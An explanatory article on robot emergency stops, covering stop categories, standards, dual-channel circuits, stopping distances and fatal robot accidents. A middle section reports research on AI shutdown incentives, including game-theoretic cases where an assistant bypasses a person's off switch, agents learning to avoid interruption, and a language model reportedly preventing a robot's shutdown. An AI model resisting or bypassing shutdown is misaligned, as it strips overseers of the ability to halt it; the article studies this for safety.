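# Emergency stops for robots: how people can halt a machine without its cooperation

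## What an emergency stop is and when it needs the robot's cooperation

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine immediately to avert danger. On a robot, it can be a button that cuts the energy to the motors or a "stop" message sent from a tablet or remote control. The two can look alike from the outside, but only the message needs the robot's cooperation, because the robot's own software has to receive it and act on it. If the software has frozen, has a bug in the routine that handles the message, or prioritizes finishing its task over stopping, the message may fail, but the button will still work.

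The stop path is everything between a person's decision to stop the robot and the robot's standstill: the person, the device, the signal, the electronics and the brakes. A stop path is independent if it works even when the software that plans and controls the robot's motion has failed or does not cooperate. Most of the vocabulary comes from factory machinery, and people use "stop" for several different things.

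### The kinds of stop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the basic rules in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), which defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress. For example, a worker might hit the red button after seeing a colleague's sleeve caught in a gripper. The function must be available at all times and override all other operations, but it must not interfere with other protection, such as a mechanism that frees trapped people.

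A safeguard triggers a protective stop, so no person has to decide to stop the robot. *Robot stopping functions*, a chapter in a safety manual from the robot maker ABB, gives the example of a presence-sensing device connected to a safety input on the robot's controller. When somebody steps into the cell, the arm halts. A normal stop ends ordinary work, as when an operator presses "stop" at the end of a shift and the arm parks. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the new edition calls for a safety function for the normal stop too.

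An emergency stop must also stay in effect until someone deliberately resets it. The button latches, meaning it stays down after it is pressed, and no start command works while it is down. ISO (2006) made mechanical latching and a manual reset compulsory. A person resets the button by releasing it, usually with a twist or a pull. This must not set the robot moving, which takes a separate start command. A colleague outside the cell might think the trouble is over and pull the button out while a technician is still inside, so ISO also calls for the machine's instructions to require an inspection before any reset.

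ISO (1996) described the emergency stop as a backup measure, and the current edition of the standard still forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards such as fences and light curtains. ISO (1996) also warned about portable control panels that a worker can unplug, since a disconnected stop button looks the same as a working one. A working button stops only the equipment in its span of control. By default that span covers the whole machine, but designers may divide a production line into sections, for instance where stopping everything would create new hazards.

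The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts the ways a machine can come to rest into three stop categories, based on what happens to the power. *Stop Category*, a documentation page from the robot maker Rainbow Robotics, describes their effect on a robot arm. Fenion's *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* matches each category to a motor drive function and to typical uses.

| Stop category | Sequence | Function in the drive | Typical use |
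|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power at once | Safe torque off | Conveyors |
| 1 | Brake under control, then remove power | Safe stop 1 | Presses, loads with a lot of inertia |
| 2 | Brake under control, keep power on and hold position | Safe stop 2 | Vertical axes, axes that must stay in step |

Safe torque off keeps a motor from receiving the energy it needs to produce torque. Rainbow Robotics notes that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is allowed only for additional protective stops.

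A category 0 stop is not always the quickest, because a motor without power coasts to a halt, which Fenion says often takes considerably longer than controlled braking. If an arm has brakes in its joints, each joint may instead brake as fast as it can, according to the *Glossaries* of one robot manual, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, while a category 1 stop keeps to the path. But a category 1 stop relies on working electronics during the controlled braking. In the robot that the manual describes, the power goes off after one second or at standstill, which limits how long the stop depends on those electronics.

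A stopped machine's safe state, in which it no longer threatens anyone, is not always the state without power. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, mentions vertical axes without brakes, which can still drop after someone has safely shut off the compressed air. Magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism, may have to stay on through an emergency stop for a similar reason. A humanoid that falls over when its motors lose power is an extreme case. Yet ISO also requires a design in which the person at the button need not consider the effects of pressing it. That seems achievable for a fenced arm with sound brakes, but it is hard for a machine that may topple onto someone, and a person who knows about the risk may well hesitate to press the button.

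### Degrees of independence

Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Independence is a matter of degree, and the useful test is which faults the stop can still work during. For example, on a wheeled robot with an arm, four different designs could connect to the same red button on its back.

The simplest emergency stop uses a separate wire. The button's contacts sit in the circuit that feeds the motors, or in the line that must carry a signal before the drives deliver any power. Pressing the button opens the contacts and cuts the power without involving any program. The stop therefore works even if every computer on board has crashed, a software update has gone wrong, an intruder is on the network or the robot's planner has a goal that favours carrying on. Faults in the stopping hardware can still defeat it,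 such as contacts that have welded shut, a short circuit that bridges the button or worn-out brakes. Designers commonly guard against the electrical faults with two sets of contacts and a check that they agree.

An emergency stop is more flexible when the button is connected to a separate certified computer, which has its own processors and program and can brake one axis gently while cutting power to another. This computer should also be safety-rated, meaning that its makers design and verify it to keep dangerous failures below a stated rate. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* gives the same ratings for the button on the robot's control stick and the input for a customer's own button. Both have performance level d, the second highest of five, and a "Category 3" structure, in which a single fault does not disable the function. (This category is unrelated to the stop categories above.) If the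 robot detects a discrepancy in either function, it makes a category 1 stop, and other faults lead to a category 0 stop, so a detected fault in the stop path itself halts the arm. A good safety computer still works after any failure of the main computer and after one hardware fault of its own. Unlike a hard-wired stop, however, it can fail because someone with a laptop made a mistake in its program or settings, such as assigning a button to the wrong section of the machine.

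A cheaper design runs a separate program on the same computer to monitor the button and command the drives to stop. This program keeps working if the motion program crashes or enters an endless loop, provided that the operating system still gives it time to run. If the operating system freezes, the memory fills up or the processor dies, the stop fails too. A motion program with permission to end other programs can also end this one, by accident or otherwise.

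In the last design, the motion software itself checks the button between two steps of its work, so the stop survives only faults elsewhere, such as in a camera or a gripper. This is a perfectly good normal stop for a person who has simply changed her mind, but if the robot's control program has gone wrong, she has to rely on that same program to stop the robot.

An emergency stop depends on the robot's cooperation as much as the most dependent part of its signal path does. A certified safety computer adds little if the button's signal reaches it through an app on the main computer, and a buyer who sees only the red button cannot tell whether it does.

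### Making the robot willing to be stopped

Another approach, from artificial intelligence research, leaves the robot able to defeat its off switch but tries to remove its reason to do so. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from the worry that almost any task gives a machine a reason to stay on, because it can't complete the task while it is off. They propose a robot that aims to benefit the person but is unsure what would benefit them.

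In the game, the robot moves first. It can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce what it intends and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or turns it off. Being off is worth 0. Suppose the robot believes its action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected harm that the person's veto prevents.

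A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, since it gets 10 either way. This holds only if the person never errs. If she wrongly blocks a good action one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and the certain robot does better by bypassing her. With the figures above, and a person who is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one, the uncertain robot does better by waiting as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot's confidence that the action is good rises from 60% to 95%, that limit falls to 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

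A robot that is willing to be switched off needs the right amount of uncertainty about what people want. If it is too unsure, it is of little use to them, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had another source, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, find out what it wants to know and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a finding by Milli and others that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows literal orders, such as an emergency stop. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the game's result presupposes a machine already trying to serve a human's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

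All of this also assumes that the robot and the person see the same things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, the assistant knows which version the code suits, and neither knows what the other knows. Code for 1.0 is worth +3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0. Code for 2.0 is worth +5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to allow the code on 2.0 and block it on 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. So even with a helpful assistant and a rational person, the best policy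 bypasses the person half the time. The paper also shows that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

A worker beside a robot is usually in that position. She can see the colleague behind the pallet when the robot may not, and the robot has joint readings that she lacks. This is a strong reason not to rely on the robot's incentives alone to stop it. An independent stop path removes the robot's ability to disable its switch, which the game assumes it has.

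Orseau and Armstrong (2016) warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that a system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruption. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching them from outside. Because of rain, a person shuts it down on half its trips outside, so going out averages 0.5 and the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong propose having the robot learn as though it would never be interrupted again, and they prove that some common learning methods already do this.

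Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot sometimes prevented a shutdown.

### Five questions for every robot

Even a flawless stop circuit that works without the robot's cooperation can't help a worker who cannot reach the button, or one the arm has pinned when it comes to rest. The first question about any robot is therefore who can stop it, whether a trained operator, a bystander, or only someone in a distant control room. The second is what the command passes through, since every radio link and computer on the way can fail. The third is how long the robot takes to reach standstill after a person decides to stop it, including the time needed to reach the button. The fourth is whether it ends up braked, limp, holding its position under power, or on the floor. The fifth is who may restart it, and whether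 that person has to look before doing so.

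## The fixed industrial arm: from the button to standstill

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is about the easiest robot to stop. It stays in one place, so cables can link it to every button around it, and it does not topple when the power goes off. Engineers have also had decades to learn how its stop path fails.

An arm is stacking sacks of cement on pallets inside a fenced cell when a worker at the gate sees a colleague inside and hits the red emergency stop button at the gate. ISO divides the equipment that carries out an emergency stop into input, processing and output elements. In this example, the input is the button, the processing happens in a relay or small computer in the electrical cabinet, and the output consists of the motor drives and the brakes in the joints. The arm can move only while current flows through the button's circuit. Pressing the button interrupts the current,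 but so does a cut cable, a loose terminal or a blown fuse, so many faults stop the arm when nobody wants it to stop. The dangerous faults are those that keep current flowing after somebody has pressed the button.

### One press, step by step

Two contacts, A and B, sit behind the button and are closed while it is up. Pressing the button drives a rigid plunger against them and forces both open. Because the force comes from the hand rather than a spring, the press can break a light weld that a current surge has left on a contact. If contact A stays welded anyway, contact B still opens. A worse fault occurs when the contact block falls off the back of the button, because the plunger can't reach the contacts and both stay closed. Some button makers therefore add a contact that opens as soon as the block comes off, which stops the arm.

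Each contact has its own wires to the cabinet, an arrangement called a dual-channel circuit. Suppose a forklift crushes the cable and the two wires of channel A touch. Current now bypasses contact A, so channel A stays live when the worker presses the button, but channel B goes dead and the arm stops. If a wire of channel A touches a wire of channel B instead, the next press may still work, because both contacts open. But the circuit has lost its redundancy, because a weld in contact A can now keep both channels live.

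Safety controllers use test pulses to check for shorts between the two channels. The controller interrupts the current in channel A, commonly for less than a millisecond, and does the same in channel B at a different moment. If the interruption doesn't appear where that channel returns to the controller, another wire is feeding current into it, and the controller stops the arm. Test pulses can't detect a short between channel A's own two wires, such as in a crushed cable, because the interruption passes through the short just as it would through the button's closed contact. That fault shows up only when somebody presses the button and only one channel loses current, which is a good reason to press every stop button periodically, even when nothing is wrong.

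In the cabinet, the channels end in either a safety relay, which has one fixed function, or a safety controller, which runs its own certified program. Either one enables the arm only while both channels are live. A safety relay has two internal switches in series, so if one welds shut, the other still cuts the output. An auxiliary contact mechanically linked to the welded switch then blocks the next reset. A safety controller typically has two processors that compute the output separately and compare results.

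So far the software that plans the arm's motion has played no part, so a crash just before the press would have changed nothing.

A drive is the power electronics that feed a motor. The signal enters it through safe torque off (STO) inputs, which are described in manuals for general-purpose drives. Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* describes two channels on which 18 to 24 volts allow motion and 0 to 6 volts put the drive in its safe state. According to the *S300 Product Safety Guide*, for a Kollmorgen drive, the motor also loses power if the STO input goes open-circuit, so a broken wire is harmless here too. But if a wire touches the 24-volt supply, its channel stays at the voltage that allows motion, and stopping the arm then depends on the other channel.

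Technicians can create the same condition on purpose. Aerotech's connector has a supply pin whose only permitted use is to defeat STO, and Kollmorgen's *S300 Safety Guide* (2015) tells customers who do not need the function to wire its input directly to 24 volts. If somebody forgets to remove such a bridge after a bench test, the motor may keep running when the button is pressed, even though the button latches and the relay clicks as usual.

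Inside the drive, power transistors switch a DC voltage on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that makes the motor's magnetic field rotate. STO blocks the signals that turn the transistors on. Crashed motion software may keep sending position commands, but they can no longer switch the transistors. Even a transistor that has failed and conducts permanently cannot keep the motor turning, because rotation requires all of them to switch in sequence. At worst, two failed transistors can turn the motor part of a revolution and hold it there, which the gearbox reduces to a small movement of the joint.

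Finally the brakes close. A spring presses each brake shut and a current holds it open, so losing power applies the brake. *Holding brake*, a page from a motor manual, describes a 24-volt brake of this kind that blocks the rotor once the current is off. A short to the supply could hold a brake open, and designers can guard against this by cutting the brake current in two places. But a joint usually has only one brake, so the two channels from the button end at a single set of friction linings, and comparing the channels' signals can't reveal a worn or oily lining. A brake test can detect the problem by having the motor push against the closed brake while a sensor checks for slip. For axes that lift against gravity, Kollmorgen calls for a brake with 30% more torque than the maximum load requires, and for a reliable way to detect a brake that no longer reaches its specified torque.

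### What safe torque off leaves undone

Safe torque off (STO) only removes the motor's torque, so the motor coasts unless something brakes it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes STO as a function that helps prevent an unintended start and is not meant to stop a motor.

STO does not hold a hanging load either; the brake has to do that. Schneider Electric's *Requirements for Using the Safety-Related Function STO* warns that the drive loses its output immediately, while the holding brake takes time to close. If the brake takes a tenth of a second, a freely falling load drops about 5 cm and is moving at about 1 metre per second when the brake engages. Friction in the gearbox makes the real drop smaller, but a hand between the gripper and the pallet may have less than 5 cm of clearance.

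The drive also stays live. Schneider Electric points out that STO removes power only from the motor, leaving the mains voltage and the drive's internal direct voltage in place. The company counts this as an advantage because a machine without external power switches costs less and responds faster. But an electrician who opens the cabinet after an emergency stop risks an electric shock.

A mechanic who wants to climb into the cell needs protection against unexpected start-up, and ISO states that an emergency stop does not count as such protection. The STO function behind the stop is meant to prevent unexpected start-up, but anyone passing by can pull the button out again. A main switch secured with the mechanic's own padlock stays off until she removes the lock.

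### When braking first is better

Kollmorgen recommends a fixed order for its S300 drive: brake the motor to zero speed under control, disable the drive, block any hanging load mechanically, and only then activate STO. This is essentially a category 1 stop with a mechanical block added. Whether it is better than cutting the power immediately depends on who or what is in danger.

ABB's *Product specification* (2021) allows a direct comparison for the IRB 760-450/3.2, a palletizing arm with a payload of 450 kg and a reach of 3.2 m. ABB tested one axis at a time, at maximum speed, with the arm fully stretched out and fully loaded.

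| Moving axis | Category 0 | Category 1 | Mains failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (turns the whole arm) | 32.9° in 0.75 s | 54.3° in 1.19 s | 37.8° in 0.80 s |
| 2 (lower arm) | 20.4° in 0.47 s | 41.4° in 1.04 s | 24.3° in 0.49 s |
| 3 (upper arm) | 21.5° in 0.48 s | 39.4° in 0.83 s | 27.0° in 0.54 s |

At a radius of 3.2 m, 32.9° is an arc of 1.8 m and 54.3° is an arc of 3.0 m, so with category 0 the gripper travels 1.2 m less toward a colleague standing in its path. Fenion's warning that a motor without power often takes longer to stop applies to machines that coast, and this arm has brakes. The last column shows that the arm also stops when the whole factory loses power, only slightly later than after a press of the button.

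The hard stop can create hazards. For a newer arm, the IRB 6760-200/3.2, ABB's *Product specification* (2025) lists accelerations at the load, gravity included, of up to 27 m/s² in controlled motion and up to 50 m/s² in an emergency stop. With the full 200 kg load, the gripper has to withstand about 10,000 newtons instead of 5,400. If it cannot, the part flies off, possibly over the fence. The arm may also swing off its programmed path and cause a collision if it is reaching into a press or between two fixtures.

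Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that frequent use of STO also wears out the brakes in the company's arms, which are meant to hold a position, not to slow the arm down. Doosan recommends controlled braking unless STO is necessary. According to its *Measurement Methods and Conditions*, a forced stop of the shoulder can jolt the elbow out of position, and vice versa, so Doosan also records how far a neighbouring joint slips when it measures category 0 stops.

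A category 1 stop depends on working electronics, and makers handle this differently. On Doosan's arms, the system switches to STO if the joints do not slow down as planned. Schneider Electric's drive does not monitor the controlled braking, so the machine builder has to add an external safety relay that cuts the torque after a set delay, whether or not the motor has slowed down. If the motion software crashes at full speed, it could keep driving the arm for the whole delay. Category 1 is therefore sensible only with monitored braking or a very short delay, and in a cell where the arm's longer swing cannot reach anyone.

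### The standards and the rate of dangerous failures

Five standards divide up the press described above.

| Standard | What it governs | Its part in the press |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | The emergency stop function | Latching, reset, priority over other commands |
| IEC 60204-1 | Electrical equipment of machines | The stop categories |
| IEC 61800-5-2 | Safety functions in motor drives | STO and controlled safe stops |
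| ISO 13849-1 | Reliability of safety-related control parts | The performance level from button to brake |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots (Part 1), their applications and cells (Part 2) | The safety functions that arm and cell must have |

Where they disagree, the robot standard wins, because ISO gives rules for a particular kind of machine precedence over general ones.

ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e, by their expected number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from working when somebody needs it, so a broken wire that stops the arm does not count. To qualify for a level, the circuit must also meet requirements for its structure and for how many of its own faults it detects.

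For example, a factory with 100 arms that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulates 600,000 operating hours annually.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 6 to 60 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 to 6 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 to 0.06 |

The boundary between performance levels d and e is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. At that rate, the factory should expect 0.06 dangerous failures over its 600,000 operating hours a year, or about one every 17 years.

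Such a failure hurts someone only if they need the stop before anyone has found the fault. Suppose workers press each arm's button in a real emergency once a year. If the factory tests its buttons annually, a hidden fault lasts six months on average, and the expected number of failed emergency presses is 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 a year. Monthly tests cut this to 0.0025 a year, or one in 400 years. This calculation is rough, but it shows that regular, inexpensive tests can matter as much as a better circuit.

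For one of its arms, Doosan publishes a rate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour for STO with brake control (category 0), which is level e, and 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ for controlled braking followed by STO (category 1), which is level d. In the factory with 100 arms, that means one failure in about 58 years for category 0 and one in less than four years for category 1. On this arm, then, the category 1 stop is gentler on the arm and its load but fails more often. If a customer adds her own button and relay, their failure rates add to these, because a failure in any part can disable the stop.

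These rates say nothing about a technician who assigns the button to the wrong cell, or a stack of pallets in front of it.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 changed the required levels. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the old edition required level d and a structure that tolerates a single fault for safety-related control functions in general. The new Part 2 gives each function its own default. A protective stop and the enabling function on a hand-held control unit need level d, but an emergency stop needs only level c. A designer may depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. The revision also creates a class of very weak robots, whose controls usually need only level b.

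The red button can now be less reliable than the light curtain because it is a backup. A light curtain may have to stop the arm many times a shift, and the button perhaps once a year. Still, at the bottom of level c, the factory with 100 arms could have almost two emergency stops fail each year, and the person who presses a button has usually run out of other protection. In many cells the problem will be smaller, because the emergency stop shares its controller, drives and brakes with the protective stop, and those parts must meet level d anyway.

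The new edition also requires more safety functions. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20, compared with just a few that the 2011 edition required of the robot itself. She is responsible for compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots and says every manufacturer, hers included, has gaps to close before the old edition lapses, probably in spring 2027. Several of the functions concern stopping. The ISO standard now has sections on limiting an arm's stopping time and distance, which a robot can do by slowing down whenever its speed and load would make the stop too long. A mandatory annex explains how to measure both. Using the emergency stop to end every shift wears down the brakes needed in an emergency. According to IBF Solutions, the new safety function for the normal stop is partly meant to keep people from misusing the emergency stop.

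The standard also now covers cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. Both parts have a section on it, and the instruction handbook must address it. ABB's 2025 specification illustrates why. The emergency stop button on the IRB 6760's controller is set to category 0 by default, but a system parameter can change the category. An intruder who could alter such a setting could change how the robot stops without access to the button. On an arm with the IRB 760's figures, switching from category 0 to category 1 would lengthen the swing after a press from 33° to 54°, and everything would look normal until somebody measured it. A stop circuit made only of two contacts and a relay has no such setting to alter, but few modern cells rely on such a circuit alone.

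### The hand-held teaching unit

Programmers teach an arm its movements with a teach pendant, a portable control unit with motion keys and usually its own red button. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety agency, notes that the programmer may be inside the space where the arm moves, so activating the wrong function can injure her. The fence can't protect her there, so she relies on an enabling device and a speed limit of at most 250 mm per second under the 2025 standard.

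The usual enabling device is a spring-loaded, three-position switch under the fingers of the hand that holds the pendant. It prevents motion when released, allows motion when held lightly in the middle position, and prevents motion again when squeezed hard. Even in the middle position, the arm moves only if the programmer also presses a motion key. The third position exists because some frightened people drop what they are holding and others clench it. If the switch only had to be held down, a programmer who clenched her fist as the arm pinned her would keep the arm moving. After a hard squeeze, the switch must not allow motion as it passes back through the middle position, so the programmer has to release it completely before she can enable motion again.

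The enabling device triggers a protective stop that does not latch, so the programmer can carry on as soon as she has the switch in the middle position again. Its great advantage is that her hand is already on it, but the switch and the speed limit would each be of little use without the other. If she takes half a second to clench her fist, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 12.5 cm. The IRB 6760's base axis can turn at 110° per second, which is about 6 metres per second at a radius of 3.2 m, so at full speed the arm would travel 3 m in the same half-second.

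A pendant's red button can be carried away, unlike one fixed to a post. On many arms, unplugging the pendant opens the stop circuit and halts the arm. That is safe but inconvenient for a factory that shares one pendant among several arms, so some controllers let a technician bridge the connection and keep the arm running. The unplugged pendant may then lie on a bench next to a moving arm, where its red button does nothing. Wireless pendants can create the same hazard. An arm should stop when it loses contact with the pendant that controls it, as some mobile robots do, but a pendant that someone has signed off or paired with another arm looks just like an active one.

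ISO has a separate clause for portable control stations. It includes rules for resetting an emergency stop on cableless ones, whose holder may be out of sight of the cell. Common remedies for inactive stop buttons include lighting the button red only while it is active, covering it when it is not, and locking unplugged pendants in a cupboard. Above all, each cell needs at least one fixed button that always works, because a person in a panic will hit whatever is red and close.

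### How long the worker's stop takes

The worker at the gate has just seen her colleague inside the fence while the IRB 760 swings at full speed. Suppose she needs one second to grasp the problem and decide to act, which is quick for something unexpected, and another second to reach a button two steps away. Suppose also that the relay and drives take 0.05 seconds to respond. The remaining time until standstill is ABB's figure for a category 0 stop of the base axis.

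| Stage | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and deciding (assumed) | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |
| Reaching the button (assumed) | 1.00 s | 2.00 s |
| Relay and drives (assumed) | 0.05 s | 2.05 s |
| Arm brakes to standstill (ABB) | 0.75 s | 2.80 s |

More than two thirds of the time passes before the contacts open. If ABB halved the arm's stopping time, the total would fall by only 13%. Moving the button within arm's reach of the worker would save more, and a sensor that does not need her to act would save the whole two seconds.

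Small arms stop sooner. For the IRB 14050, which carries about half a kilogram, ABB's *Product specification* (2019) gives 0.37 seconds and 23° for the base axis in a category 0 stop. But arms with similar stopping times can travel different distances. The IRB 6760-200/3.2 has the same nominal reach as the IRB 760 and stops its base axis in almost the same time, 0.74 seconds, but it turns through 47.8°, an arc of 2.7 m, compared with 1.8 m for the IRB 760.

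The published figures are also less precise than they look. ABB's come from moving one axis at a time, and an arm moving several axes at once may take more or less time to stop. There is also a brief delay after the stop signal, during which an accelerating arm keeps accelerating. A heavy load gains less speed, so it can sometimes stop in a shorter distance than a light one. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* gives mean values from tests and simulation for category 0 stops of one of the company's arms, so some stops will exceed them. It recommends checking the stopping distance once a year because brakes wear unevenly.

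The graphs of stopping time and distance in Epson's *Appendix C*, measured from when a safeguard opens, apply only to a robot in working order. To allow for a single failure, the reader has to add 500 milliseconds to the stopping time and assume that each axis keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop. A cautious designer would plan the fence for that case.

ABB asks customers to measure the stopping time and distance themselves, with the real load, speed and tools. The technician runs an axis up to full speed, presses the emergency stop, reads both values from a log, and repeats this for every button installed. This takes a while, but it also exposes any button that doesn't work.

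### Why a button cannot replace a fence

ISO 13855 turns stopping time into distance. It sets out how far from a hazard a light curtain, pressure mat or interlocked gate has to be so that the machine stops before a person can get there. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the main formula of the current edition, from 2024:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the minimum distance in millimetres, and K is the speed of the approaching person, 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand. T is the whole system's response time. DDS allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z covers factors such as measurement errors and fading brakes. A designer who measures T must use the longest of ten measurements. If the faster speed gives a distance above 500 mm, she may recalculate with the walking speed, but the result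 must be at least 500 mm.

For a light curtain in front of the IRB 760, T is 0.8 seconds, with 0.05 for the electronics and 0.75 for the arm. The faster speed gives 1,600 mm, so the designer may use walking speed, which reduces K × T to 1,600 mm/s × 0.8 s = 1,280 mm. With the two supplements, the curtain stands somewhat more than 1.3 m from the nearest point the arm can reach, which is practical in most factories.

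Without the curtain, stopping the arm depends on the worker with the button. ISO (2024) measures T from when the sensing function responds, but here the worker is the sensor, so her two seconds must also count if the arm is to stop in time. T rises to 2.8 seconds and K × T to 4,480 mm. She would have to watch a strip of floor about four and a half metres wide and start to act as soon as someone stepped onto it. A person who walked in where the curtain used to be would reach the arm's range after about 0.8 seconds, before the worker at the gate had decided to do anything.

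Even that comparison is too favorable to the button, because it assumes that somebody is watching. If the worker has gone to fetch more pallets, nobody presses the button and T has no upper limit. A light curtain reacts whenever someone crosses it, and a fixed fence does not have to react at all. The standard's scope lists light curtains and other contactless sensors, mats, gates and controls that an operator uses to run the machine, but not emergency stop buttons. It also leaves out safeguards that people can carry closer to the hazard than the calculated distance, such as pendants.

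The formula does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. A light curtain at the edge of the cell also does not protect someone who is already inside when the arm starts. The emergency stop may be her last protection, if she can reach a button or someone outside has seen her.

To restart a Doosan arm, the operator has to release the stop and then switch the motors' power back on. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also covers where to place manual controls that affect safety, such as a reset button, relative to the people they might endanger. This includes controls that someone can reach from inside the protected area. If the reset button is within reach, a person inside could lean out past the light curtain, press it, and be standing next to the arm when it starts.

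## Robot accidents at work: why the stop did not protect the victim

The worker at the gate could stop the arm within three seconds because she saw her colleague in danger. In several of the deaths officials have investigated, nobody was watching, and some victims probably did not expect the robot to move.

### Pinned out of sight

On 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator at a die-casting plant in Michigan entered the working area of a running hydraulic robot, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor with an air gun. The robot was taking castings out of a machine, cooling them in a tank and placing them in a press, about one a minute. The back of the robot swung into him and pinned him against a steel pole. According to *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a bulletin from the CDC, the US public health agency, this was the first documented death involving a robot in the United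 States.

Opening the gate in the safety rail would have stopped the robot, but the operator could get in without using the gate. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, describes gaps of 81 cm at one end of the rail, about the width of a door, and 48 cm at the other. He may instead have climbed over or through the rail. None of the investigators' accounts gives the position of an emergency stop button or mentions anyone pressing one.

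A man pinned between a robot and a pole could not have used a button on the control panel, so he depended on somebody else noticing. The operator of the next machine couldn't see him, but heard an air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes, went to look, and found him slumped but upright. The robot had stalled against the man's body and was still pressing on his chest. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin explain in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986) that it kept pressing because it had not completed its programmed movement.

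He died five days later of brain damage after cardiac arrest. His family refused an autopsy, but he had no outward signs of crushing and his X-rays were clear. The sustained pressure rather than the blow therefore probably killed him, and an early stop that also released him might have saved his life.

The pole was a safety measure, meant to keep the arm out of the aisle if the robot went out of control. NIOSH suggests that the victim's behaviour may have been the major factor, since he had recently completed a week of training and colleagues had warned him. That seems too lenient towards the plant, because those colleagues had seen him inside the running cell before and nobody had closed a gap as wide as a door.

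*Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) describes a similar death in October 1986 at a plant that made car parts. A robot moving starter-motor housings knocked a 51-year-old operator backwards onto a conveyor and pressed down on his chest. He had worked with the cell for nine years, and the same robot had hit him on the head ten months earlier. The fence here also had unguarded openings.

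Afterwards the plant strung a taut cord through the workstation. Pushing or pulling it triggers an emergency stop, which helps a victim who can still move an arm. The plant also added a stop button to the teach pendant and set a time limit for each programmed movement, after which the robot automatically loses drive power. The time limit works even if the victim is alone and unconscious, but it stops the motors from pushing without lifting the robot off.

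### A robot that is only waiting

A robot in automatic mode may stand still because it is waiting for a signal, such as a sensor reporting that a part is ready. To a person at the fence, it looks just like a robot that someone has stopped.

Michigan State University's *Case 135* describes a 46-year-old foreman who entered a cell to clean sensors. The press was open and on hold, but the robot that unloaded it was in automatic mode. When he handled a sensor connector, the robot's arm came forward, struck him in the back and pushed him into the open press. Handling the connector had apparently sent the robot the signal it needed to move, even though he had not touched a start button.

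The cell had a two-key system to keep people out while the robot was in automatic mode. Removing the first key from the control panel switched the robot to manual, and only then was the second key supposed to open the gate. The system was faulty, and the gate opened without the first key. The foreman could also get in without using the gate, because there was no barrier at the end of the control panel. He had left the pendant on that panel. Pressing an emergency stop before he went in would have kept the arm still whatever the sensor detected, as long as nobody reset the stop, but someone who thinks a robot has already stopped has little reason to press the button.

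Once the arm moves, it is usually too late for the victim to press the stop. Sanderson and colleagues noticed that robots had struck the 1984 victim and all four victims of earlier fatal accidents in Japan from behind. A person who doesn't see the arm coming can't react to it, even if the stop button is beside her.

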